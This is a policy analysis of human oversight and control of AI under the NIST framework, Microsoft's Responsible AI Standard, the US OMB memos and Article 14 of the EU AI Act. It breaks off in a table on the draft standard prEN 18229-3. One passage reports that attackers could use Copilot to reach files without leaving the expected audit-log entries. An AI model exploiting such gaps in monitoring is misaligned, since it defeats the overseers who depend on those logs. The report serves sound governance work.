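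The April 2026 concept note for critical infrastructure is more specific about failure. One of its examples is a system that degrades gracefully, which means it falls back to a reduced but safe way of working. At a water plant, this would give operators some time to act after the alarm. The note is only a plan for a profile, so operators have nothing to follow yet.

### Firm instructions or free choice

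NIST leaves so much open because organisations and their systems differ. It presents the Playbook's actions as tactics for organisations to apply "within their own contexts". It points out that every organisation has finite resources for managing risk, and that a small one may find it impractical to keep separate teams for development, risk management and auditing. It also contrasts an open-ended chatbot on the public internet with one that gives template answers along a fixed path, and considers the second much easier to map, measure and manage. A rule that suited one of these chatbots would probably be useless or wasteful for the other.

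The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, thinks the same text can support firmer instructions. Its series of articles, *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, set out to distil NIST's recommendations into "actionable, easy-to-understand instructions" and made some of them stronger. NIST suggests that organisations identify whether an alternative without AI would be more trustworthy. EPIC tells them to switch to that alternative if it remains more trustworthy after they have tried to resolve the system's problems. The benefits office could satisfy NIST's wording with a memo comparing the AI system with random checks, but EPIC's might require it to go back to random checks. EPIC also reads the manage function as urging companies to spend resources on a meaningful structure for transparency and accountability. EPIC cannot enforce any of this, but a board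 that wanted to adopt the framework as binding policy could start from EPIC's wording.

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), part of the state's AI policy, gives a much shorter set of rules and links them to NIST's functions, including the clear roles called for in Govern 2.1. For repetitive work, such as reading scanned text with AI, staff may check a sample. Before releasing other work, a reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." Higher-risk uses need a more detailed account of the risks and of the human review.

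Oregon specifies who is responsible and when they must check, which the Playbook does not. But someone can accept the blame for an error without having had a real chance of finding it. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* describes people who take the blame for failures of automated systems they had little control over. NIST lists the paper as reading for both Govern 3.2 and Map 3.5.

Organisations may use as little of the framework as they like, so even an exact count of its users would be a poor guide to how many of them oversee their systems well.

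### Microsoft's goal on oversight and control

A company that wants consistent practice has to turn suggestions into rules for its own staff. Microsoft (2022) did this in version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, which sets requirements for its product development teams. The company already had six AI principles but found that teams needed "concrete and actionable guidance" on how to uphold them. The standard came out in June 2022, seven months before the NIST framework, so it did not start as an implementation of that framework. It may have had some influence on NIST, which lists it among the Playbook's resources.

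Goal A5 of the standard covers human oversight and control and applies to all of Microsoft's AI systems. Suppose a Microsoft team is building the fraud system for the benefits office. The team first identifies everyone who will troubleshoot, manage, operate, oversee or control the system, and records their responsibilities in its impact assessment. It then works out which screens, alerts, reports and teaching materials these people need to understand the system's intended uses, how to interact with it, how to interpret what it does, and when and how to override or interrupt it. The people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The team documents which part of the design supports each oversight or control task.

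The team then has to define how it will evaluate whether people can carry out each task "in realistic conditions of system use", and with what metrics. Microsoft recommends that user researchers, who study how people work with a product, design these evaluations. The team also sets release criteria, runs the evaluation on a version close to release and documents the results. For the fraud system, it might give forty caseworkers their usual workload with ten wrong flags hidden in it, and require them to cancel eight of the ten on average. These numbers are invented, because the standard leaves such figures to the team.

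If the caseworkers cancel only six, the team consults the reviewers named in its impact assessment and writes a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it. If the system is a Sensitive Use, the team must also consult Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. That category includes systems with consequential effects on people's legal status or life opportunities, so a system that can lead to the loss of benefits would presumably qualify.

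Goal A5 goes well beyond the European checklist and covers most of the five questions. The team must name the overseers, give them the information they need, make clear what they can do and test whether they can do it. A realistic test would soon have shown whether Birch's training video worked. The team must also teach the overseers when to intervene, though the standard sets no time limit.

The rule still has gaps. A team writes its own release criteria and can release a product that misses them if it has a plan. Microsoft is stricter about whether a system does its job. If the evidence does not support an intended use, the team has to withdraw that use from its customer materials, close the gap or discontinue the system. The standard also requires teams to decide how often to repeat their evaluations of fitness for purpose, but not the oversight tests in A5. Caseworkers who did well in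 a trial before launch might do worse after a year of mostly correct flags, and a single trial would not reveal that. When a customer rather than Microsoft is responsible for oversight, the team only has to give guidance on how to evaluate it. Most customers of a fraud system would be in that position, and some would not read the guidance.

### The current standard and the published evidence

Microsoft has since replaced this version. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, released on 1 September 2026, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped to redesign the standard. It now has a Developer Chapter for the AI that Microsoft builds and, for the first time, a Deployer Chapter for applications that it gets from other companies. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application, while others apply only in particular scenarios, such as when a system acts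 as an agent.

The Deployer Chapter covers oversight in terms similar to NIST's. Teams provide training and guidance for the operators who monitor a system, detect anomalies and intervene, along with a way to override or halt the system. Microsoft says its work aligns with NIST's four functions, to which it adds a central review before release. Alignment with such broad functions doesn't establish whether the company meets Map 3.5 or any other single outcome. The report also describes oversight in less detail than the old Goal A5, particularly on testing the people who do it.

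Microsoft publishes mainly counts and case studies as evidence. Between July 2025 and June 2026, it carried out more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. These totals show that the review process is large, but they would be more informative if Microsoft had also reported how many products the reviewers delayed, changed or stopped.

The case studies describe real controls. One covers Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers. The user must approve each action that sends or changes content, unless the original instructions already gave permission. Before release, the team tested whether Cowork would produce harmful content, stay on task and resist attempts to manipulate it. The case study reports good results but gives no figures. It also doesn't cover how users behave, such as whether they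 read an email before approving it.

In another case, Microsoft's human resources staff use AI to summarise employees' enquiries and draft replies, and an adviser reviews and completes each reply. Microsoft reports that the department handled 20 per cent more cases and that 72 per cent of advisers used the tool each month, but it doesn't report how often they corrected a draft. That figure would be useful because the company's own researchers found that people who used AI for a task reported less critical thinking. Advisers may be handling more cases because the drafts are good, which would be a success, or because they are reading less carefully.

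The most revealing item in the report is a gap in the audit log that a customer's administrators rely on. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to reach files without leaving the expected entries in that log. A separate logging system had captured the activity, and Microsoft searched more than 90 million log entries, found no evidence of harm to customers, and repaired the fault. Before the repair, an administrator could have checked the audit log every day and missed such an intrusion. Goal A5 requires a team to work out what its overseers need to see, and this case shows why the team should also test whether the display is complete.

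### Separating oversight from control

Microsoft's old goal had both "oversight" and "control" in its title and did not distinguish them. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, think that confusing the two terms, as much of the literature does, is harmful. They fear that vague rules on human oversight, including those in the NIST framework and the EU AI Act, will lead people to believe that someone can prevent a failure when that person can only discover it later.

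Manheim and Homewood define control as action taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. It includes programmed limits, isolated test environments and people who must approve a step before it happens. Oversight either takes place afterwards or belongs to policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs the damage or gives people a reason to avoid the next failure. They call the two together "supervision". Oversight can help prevent harm only by leading to control, so an alarm about strange behaviour is of no use if nobody can stop the system.

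By these definitions, the shutdown in NIST's Manage 2.4 is control, while the later review of root causes and a claimant's right to appeal are oversight. The benefits office needs to know whether it has control or oversight, because a claimant who wins an appeal after six weeks has still gone those weeks without benefits.

Manheim and Homewood then ask what each method needs to work. Control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge quickly enough. Nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection by hand, for example. A sound arrangement can also fail when circumstances change. A self-driving car may depend on an adult passenger to take over in heavy rain, but that plan fails once the service starts to carry children by themselves. They also warn that a human in the loop who only approves decisions already made gives an automated process only the appearance of oversight.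 An organisation should therefore have to argue, for each risk, that its supervision is sufficient.

To support that argument, they propose a standard record with seven fields. The table shows how the benefits office might complete the record for two of its methods.

| Field | Caseworker review | Monthly analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Review of each fraud flag | Comparison of flags across types of claim |
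| Timing and type | Before a payment stops; control | After the decisions; oversight |
| Risk addressed | A wrong suspension | Too many flags on one group, such as the self-employed |
| Human involvement | A caseworker confirms or cancels each flag | An analyst reports to the director |
| Conditions for it to work | Ten minutes per claim, the full file and authority to cancel | Complete records and a director who acts on the report |
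| Ways it can fail | Fatigue, backlogs, deference to the system | Late discovery, harm that the office cannot undo |
| Review plan | Planted wrong flags every quarter | Yearly comparison with successful appeals |

The fields for conditions and failures are the most valuable, because neither the European checklist nor NIST's documentation questions directly cover what would make the oversight itself stop working. With this record on file, an inspector who found caseworkers spending two minutes on a claim would know at once that the office had broken its own conditions.

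Manheim and Homewood also suggest that organisations with no other measure multiply coverage by detection by remediation. If caseworkers review half of all flags, notice 60 per cent of the wrong ones they see, and get 90 per cent of those corrected in time, the office corrects about 27 per cent of its wrong flags (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9). This assumes that wrong flags are as common among unreviewed cases as among reviewed ones. The measure is crude, but it prevents an office from reporting only the 90 per cent correction rate for the errors its caseworkers notice.

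Control and oversight overlap more than their definitions suggest. The paper's category of active oversight includes people who monitor a system in real time and step in, which looks very much like control, and Manheim and Homewood acknowledge that some arrangements bridge the two. They also describe a factory line with a human quality inspector, which a manager could document either as one system with a person in the loop or as an automated system with a person overseeing it. If the label can depend on where a manager draws the system's boundary, the record of conditions and failures will probably be more useful than the label.

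Their last proposal is a five-level scale, adapted from another Microsoft document, the Responsible AI Maturity Model. At the lowest level an organisation neither defines its risks nor measures its supervision, and Manheim and Homewood call any controls there "safety-washing". At the highest it supervises all appropriate risks, publishes its methods before any use, even internal, and watches for new problems. Because the scale gives a lot of weight to publication, a company that tested its overseers thoroughly but kept the results private, as Goal A5 allowed, could not rise far. That seems harsh, but Manheim and Homewood reasonably reply that outsiders cannot tell such a company from one that did no testing.

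They do not think every system can reach the top of the scale. Some systems act too fast or are too poorly understood for anyone to supervise them meaningfully. If the office cannot truthfully fill in the field for conditions, it has to limit the system in advance or decide not to use it.

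## US federal agencies and high-impact AI

Private companies can choose whether to follow NIST's suggestions. US federal agencies, however, have been required to use some forms of human oversight since March 2024 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. An agency that cannot meet OMB's requirements for a system must stop using it or get an exemption.

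### Two memos and the NIST framework

The first set of rules was OMB's memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the memo in January 2025. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under that order.

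On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It keeps much of the old memo, although the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes the new memo's model as more flexible and more agency-driven.

Neither memo makes the NIST framework binding. In M-24-10, OMB encouraged agencies to draw on the framework "as appropriate" for risks that the minimum practices did not cover. M-25-21 does not mention it. The memos' requirements still overlap with the framework. For example, the duty to stop using a failing system resembles NIST's Manage 2.4, and the duty to train operators resembles Map 3.4. An agency that had worked through the framework would already have many of the documents OMB wants, but it could not offer them as proof of compliance.

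M-25-21 still appears to be in force. OMB's list of memos up to 24 June 2026 has no title that amends or replaces it, and the government's personnel office was applying it in late August. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added requirements for buying large language models, including that staff have a way to report outputs that break those principles. The September 2026 order that renamed AI "super intelligence" should not change which systems M-25-21 covers, because the memo's definition of AI comes from a statute.

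### What counts as high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to housing, credit, jobs and government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. OMB also presumes fifteen categories of use to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, biometric identification by law enforcement, decisions about federal employment, and the detection of fraud in government services. If the benefits office were a federal agency, OMB would presume its fraud system to be high-impact.

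An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting that the output is not a principal basis for the decision. Under M-24-10, only the agency's chief AI officer, the senior official responsible for its use of AI, could do this. The officer needed a documented risk assessment and had to inform OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can do it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. The agency still has to publish a summary of each determination with its justification.

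OMB adds that a use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Otherwise, an agency could avoid the rules on oversight by claiming that a person already oversees the decision.

Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices, and neither memo covers AI within national security systems. The Department of Defense does not have to list its individual uses of AI.

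### The practices that concern people

M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, operator training, human oversight, appeals, and feedback from users and the public. The table compares the practices that concern people with those in M-24-10. M-24-10's rules on notice, appeal and opting out applied only to AI that affected people's rights.

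| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator training | Periodic, specific to the product, and meant to combat automation bias | Periodic and specific to the system, with no mention of automation bias |
| Human oversight and intervention | The agency identifies decisions that the AI may not take without additional human oversight | The agency ensures oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
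| Fail-safe | Compulsory where nobody can intervene immediately | Compulsory when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices |
| Notice | The agency tells people when its use of AI leads to a decision against them | Not among the minimum practices |
| Appeal to a person | Timely human consideration, where practicable | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Opting out | A human alternative where practicable, but not for fraud detection or criminal investigation | Only in pilots, when possible |

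A fail-safe limits the harm when a person can't step in soon enough. The benefits office could set its software to keep paying a claimant until a caseworker had reviewed the fraud flag, so that a backlog of reviews wouldn't hold up money the claimant needs for rent.

The older wording on oversight was easier to check. An inspector could ask the agency which decisions its AI was not allowed to make alone, then look for cases where it had made one. The newer wording requires "suitable" oversight, which an agency can satisfy with any arrangement it can defend as suitable. The loss of notice also weakens the right to appeal. A claimant who doesn't know that software flagged the claim can contest the suspension, but has no reason to ask whether the flag was justified.

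Both memos require agencies to train and assess operators. An agency could read this as calling for something like Microsoft's Goal A5, with realistic cases and a target for how many errors people catch. But OMB sets no method or pass mark, so a short video followed by a quiz might also meet the requirement.

M-25-21 is firmer about responsibility. An independent reviewer inside the agency, who took no part in developing the system, must examine the impact assessment and record any concerns. The official who accepts the risk receives those comments and signs. After a failure, an investigator could use the signature to identify who accepted the risk, which neither voluntary framework guarantees.

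### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

Only a chief AI officer may waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it remains valid, and the agency must publish a summary. Some agencies set stricter conditions. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

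M-25-21 exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable, and let people choose whether to take part when possible. OMB does not define how long a limited duration is.

Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any other high-impact use that did not comply. They had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the practices. M-25-21 contains no penalty for an agency that continues a noncompliant use. It also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who did not get the human review that OMB requires could not use the memo to enforce it.

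### What agencies had done by April 2026

The main public evidence is the AI use case inventory, a list of AI uses that each agency compiles at least once a year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required agencies to report every high-impact use individually. The combined 2025 list has 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, more than double the previous year's 1,757, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, were in operation or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

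AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a searchable copy of the data, lists 445 uses as high-impact, or about one in eight. It lists another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not, about one for every four classified as high-impact.

There appears to be no government-wide count of how many of the 445 met the minimum practices by the deadline. The closest is a survey by the federal technology news site FedScoop, which contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

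The Department of Veterans Affairs gave the fullest account of its compliance. It filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to a stage before deployment, where the requirements do not apply. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

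Other agencies left more gaps. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and the independent review was unfinished. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.

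The Environmental Protection Agency instead reclassified a records management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same with two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These changes may well be corrections, since an office assistant does not obviously threaten anyone's rights. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no updated inventory and did not answer FedScoop's questions.

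FedScoop found hardly any waivers. In the one it describes, the Department of Energy waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool presumably did not need a waiver.

The low number of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because agencies have easier ways to avoid the required practices. A waiver requires a decision by the chief AI officer, a report to OMB and a new certification every year. But if another official determines that a system is not high-impact, none of the practices apply. An agency can also avoid needing a waiver by calling a project a pilot.

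Agencies had to publish compliance plans in 2025. FedScoop reported that most adopted OMB's definition of high-impact AI and put their chief AI officers in charge of tracking, but some had much more elaborate steps than others for deciding what met the definition. Comparisons between agencies are therefore unreliable. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* adds that agencies report on themselves and that some offices are unsure what to include.

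No audit of whether agencies met the April deadline appears to be public, either from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, or from an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 to 1,110 in a year, and that uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. These figures show how fast the work of overseeing AI is growing, but they do not measure how well agencies do it.

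### Mobile Fortify and the five questions

Immigration officers use the Mobile Fortify app to photograph a person and compare the face with government records. The app can also compare fingerprints. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection, both part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), have used it since May 2025, according to FedScoop. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists ICE's use as deployed and high-impact.

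The officer who takes the photograph is the first person who can question the result. M-25-21 requires ICE to train and assess that officer, but lets ICE decide whether a supervisor must also confirm a match.

According to the inventory entry, officers in the field work with limited information and have to search several separate systems, which the app is meant to spare them. But an officer with little other information would find it hard to notice that the app has matched the wrong person. To check a match, the officer needs an independent source, such as a passport or another database.

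OMB requires "intervention" without specifying its form. ICE could let officers disregard a match or require another form of identification before an arrest. The second rule would protect people better because it doesn't depend on an officer becoming suspicious.

The officer has to catch a false match before detaining someone, because a later appeal cannot undo a night in custody.

The DHS inventory's statement of benefits covers speed and efficiency but gives no error rate, so it doesn't show whether the arrangement works. OMB requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys a high-impact system, but ICE began using the app a month after M-25-21 came out, so it had most of a year before the documentation was due. DHS then let the deadline pass without a public update. A partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution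 told FedScoop that this did not excuse DHS.

When DHS did update its inventory, it moved several uses out of the high-impact category. One was a mobile identity service for travellers, and FedScoop found no justification for the change. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of AI for cybersecurity at DHS, gives some reason for caution about the department's labels, because it found that DHS did not verify whether it had characterised each use correctly. That audit predates Mobile Fortify. The most useful evidence about the app would be how many matches were wrong and how many of those the officers noticed, but M-25-21 does not require DHS to publish either number.

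### Checkable rules and self-certification

Binding rules have exposed some failures that would have stayed hidden under a voluntary framework. A reporter could see that NASA's assurance did not match its inventory because OMB had set both the required practices and the deadline. Nobody could make the same check on a company that had adopted NIST's framework, since the company may choose its own outcomes and publish nothing. The duty to stop using noncompliant systems also seems to have had some effect, if agencies' accounts of pausing and retiring systems are accurate.

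Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that without such measures some of the riskiest federal tools would have no real oversight. He also pointed out that two administrations with very different views on AI had kept many of the same practices. That continuity gives agencies a reason to build lasting procedures. It also weakens the excuse that they had too little time, because they had been working on such practices since March 2024.

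The objection is that agencies assess their own work, much as companies do with the European checklist. The independent reviewer works for the same agency, and the chief AI officer who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI there. The public has little information with which to check the agencies' work. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* notes that inventory entries typically describe a system in one sentence and that agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently.

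The rules make it possible to check whether an agency has an oversight procedure. That check is useful, but it shows much less about whether the people following the procedure catch mistakes. M-25-21 does not require agencies to record how often these people override the AI or whether the overrides were correct.

The definition of high-impact AI may be a bigger weakness than the waivers. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets government hiring policy, advised agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI-assisted work. The exemption comes from this review,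 which supplies the justification for the decision. OPM adds that oversight alone does not exempt a system.

This is a fair reading of "principal basis" when the review is real. A manager who reads every application before looking at the AI's summary makes their own decision. But the practices that would show whether the review is real, such as training operators and monitoring results, no longer apply once the agency decides that the review is real. An office that worked like Birch, with two minutes per case and a "confirm" button, could claim the exemption as easily as one that worked like Alder. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer guidance but objected that AI can now assess and recommend candidates without the minimum safeguards, even though its advice will probably strongly influence who gets the job.

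OPM's reasoning also assumes that agencies have enough people for these reviews. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture doubts this. M-25-21 sets no minimum staffing level and no limit on how many cases one person may review, so an agency that loses half its reviewers can keep the same written oversight procedure and give each remaining reviewer twice as many cases.

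## Article 14 of the EU AI Act and its technical standard

Unlike M-25-21, which binds only federal agencies, the EU AI Act also binds private companies. It divides the work of human oversight between two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system. In the two-lender example, the supplier of the loan-scoring system is the provider, and Alder and Birch are deployers.

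### From guideline to law

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two years after the expert group published its guidelines, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Recital 27, in the Act's non-binding introduction, refers to the guidelines and their seven requirements. Article 14 makes human oversight compulsory, but only for high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of how they are used. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists examples including sorting job applications, scoring exams and credit scoring, so the two lenders' system would qualify. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as surgical robots.

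The official wording as it stood on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, includes none of the guidelines' three modes of oversight. It also gives oversight a narrower aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The expert group also wanted oversight to protect human autonomy. If a lender's system made fair decisions but its officers no longer used their own judgment, the expert group would probably have been more concerned than an inspector will be.

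The guidelines allowed an organisation to make up for weaker oversight with more testing and stricter governance, but Article 14 does not. Its oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a provider that gives its system more autonomy must also reconsider the oversight. Meeting the Act's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness does not excuse a provider from the oversight requirement.

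### What the provider has to build

Under Article 14(1), the provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the article, concludes that an organisation cannot comply merely by writing a procedure for someone to check the output. The system has to make the check possible. Under the Act, the supplier is therefore partly responsible for Birch's screen, which leaves the application in another window.

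According to In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, recital 73 adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override and should respond to the person operating it. The loan supplier could, for example, prevent the software from sending a refusal while an officer has put the case on hold.

Article 14(3) allows the provider to build an oversight measure into the system when technically feasible, identify a measure suitable for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The hold function would be a built-in measure, and a rule that an officer must read the whole application before refusing a loan would be a measure for the deployer. The article does not specify when a provider may leave oversight to the deployer because it is cheaper.

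Whichever way the provider chooses, Article 14(4) requires it to supply the system in a form that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision;
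- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation or stop it, through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This list is considerably better than the five oversight questions in the expert group's checklist. Points (a) and (c) cover what the overseer can see and understand, which those questions left out. Under point (d), an officer needs several distinct powers, including one to undo a decision that has already taken effect. Point (e) also restores the question of what happens after someone presses the stop button, which the expert group dropped in 2020. The system has to halt in a safe state, although the provider still has to work out what that means.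 For a loan system, it might mean that applications go to manual assessment. A surgical robot that froze might be more dangerous than one that finished withdrawing its instrument.

Point (b) is the weakest because an officer can understand automation bias and still give in to it. The experiments in a later section test how often reviewers do. The verb "enable" also limits the whole list. For example, the supplier has met point (d) if its software allows officers to reverse a refusal and gives them what they need to judge it, even if no officer at Birch ever reverses one.

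### Two people for one face

The most exact rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match, for example by having a guard stop a shopper, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An inspector can check whether two people confirmed a match much more easily than whether oversight was "effective".

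The Act requires reviewers to check each match separately, which matters because a second check helps less when both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same false match in only about one case in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If they always make the same mistakes, perhaps because both trust a high similarity score, together they will still miss one in five. Real pairs of reviewers will be somewhere between these extremes. The Act does not say whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer.

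The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A European immigration service with an app like Mobile Fortify might therefore need only one officer to confirm a match, if its national legislature had judged the rule disproportionate. In these settings, someone can lose their liberty because of a false match.

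### The deployer's duty to choose its overseers

Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises Article 26(2) as requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also give these people the necessary support. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, make sure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

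The guidelines and the expert group's checklist did not require an organisation to say who its overseer was. Under Article 26, Birch has to pick actual people, and an inspector can ask what training they had. "Authority" should also rule out having a junior officer who spots mistakes but needs a manager's permission to correct them. "Support" could well include enough time to read an application, but the Act doesn't specify this.

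The training requirement in Article 26 became more important in 2026. Article 4 used to require all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that they only have to take measures to support AI literacy, on the grounds that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a heavy burden on small ones. Once Article 26 applies, the overseers of high-risk systems will still need the training their task requires.

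### Must deployers carry out the provider's measures?

Article 14(3) allows the provider to leave some oversight measures to the deployer. But Article 14 is addressed to providers, so the deployer's duty to carry out those measures must come from elsewhere in the Act, and the wording is less clear than it should be.

VDE, citing Article 26(3), lists implementing the oversight measures as one of the deployer's tasks. Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* similarly says that hospitals must ensure that doctors and other users can exercise oversight effectively. The rest of the Act supports this reading well. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take appropriate measures to use the system in accordance with those instructions. Together, these provisions seem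 to oblige Birch to follow the supplier's instructions.

The argument for a lighter duty rests on the wording of Article 26(3), which protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when implementing the measures the provider has indicated. The paragraph assumes that the deployer will implement them but does not require it. *EU AI Act human oversight* stresses that Article 14 concerns how a system is built and is separate from the deployer's obligations. A deployer could therefore argue that it has met its duty once it has assigned a competent, trained person with real authority, and that it may decide how this person works. The provider has also never seen Birch's office, and a procedure written for a national bank may make no sense for a lender with six employees.

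The stricter reading is more convincing. Without it, a provider could meet Article 14 by listing sensible measures that neither it nor the deployer had to carry out. Article 26(3) is better read as letting the deployer decide how to staff and schedule the measures.

Even so, the deployer's duty will be only as demanding as the supplier's instructions. Birch's two minutes would breach Article 26 if the supplier writes that an officer needs at least ten minutes with each refusal, but Birch would run little risk if the supplier writes only that "a qualified person should review the result". Strict instructions help suppliers by shifting the blame to customers after a failure, but they may also send those customers to a competitor.

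### What the law leaves open

Neither article sets a share of errors that overseers must catch, a minimum time for each review, or a limit on cases per person. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* identifies other gaps, including the specific skills an overseer needs, the maximum length of an oversight shift, and how often an organisation should re-examine its arrangements. It also points out that no checklist can be complete, because requirements can always be added in finer detail.

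The legislators had much the same reason as NIST to leave out numbers, since no single review time would suit both exam scoring and surgical robots. EU law usually sets broad duties and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Following the standard is voluntary, but most companies would rather do so than argue without it that they comply.

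The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, more than three months late, and mostly help organisations decide whether a system is high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes the Commission's position that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", so Birch could not escape the Act by pointing to its loan officers. The US personnel office takes nearly the opposite approach to hiring software, where a sufficiently thorough human review can take a system out of the high-impact category.

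Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on complying with the high-risk duties is still to come. Even the classification guidelines had no clear date for being finalised at the time of the draft, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

### The draft standard on human oversight

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the Act through a joint committee. Many articles on Article 14 refer to a draft called prEN 18229-1. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) reports that in January 2026 this draft was still confidential and covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. The committee then divided it. In March, the Serbian standards catalogue showed a new third part on "transparency and human oversight" (ISS, *prSRPS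 EN 18229-3*, 2026). By July, a data sheet from Luxembourg listed separate drafts for logging (Part 1), transparency (Part 2) and human oversight (prEN 18229-3) (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026).

DIN, Germany's standards body, sells the English draft of Part 3 from €105.20 and publishes the table of contents for free. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists clauses on several matters that Article 14 leaves open.

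| Open point in the Act | Clause headings in prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|
| How quickly an overseer must be able to act | "Reaction timeframe"; "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" |
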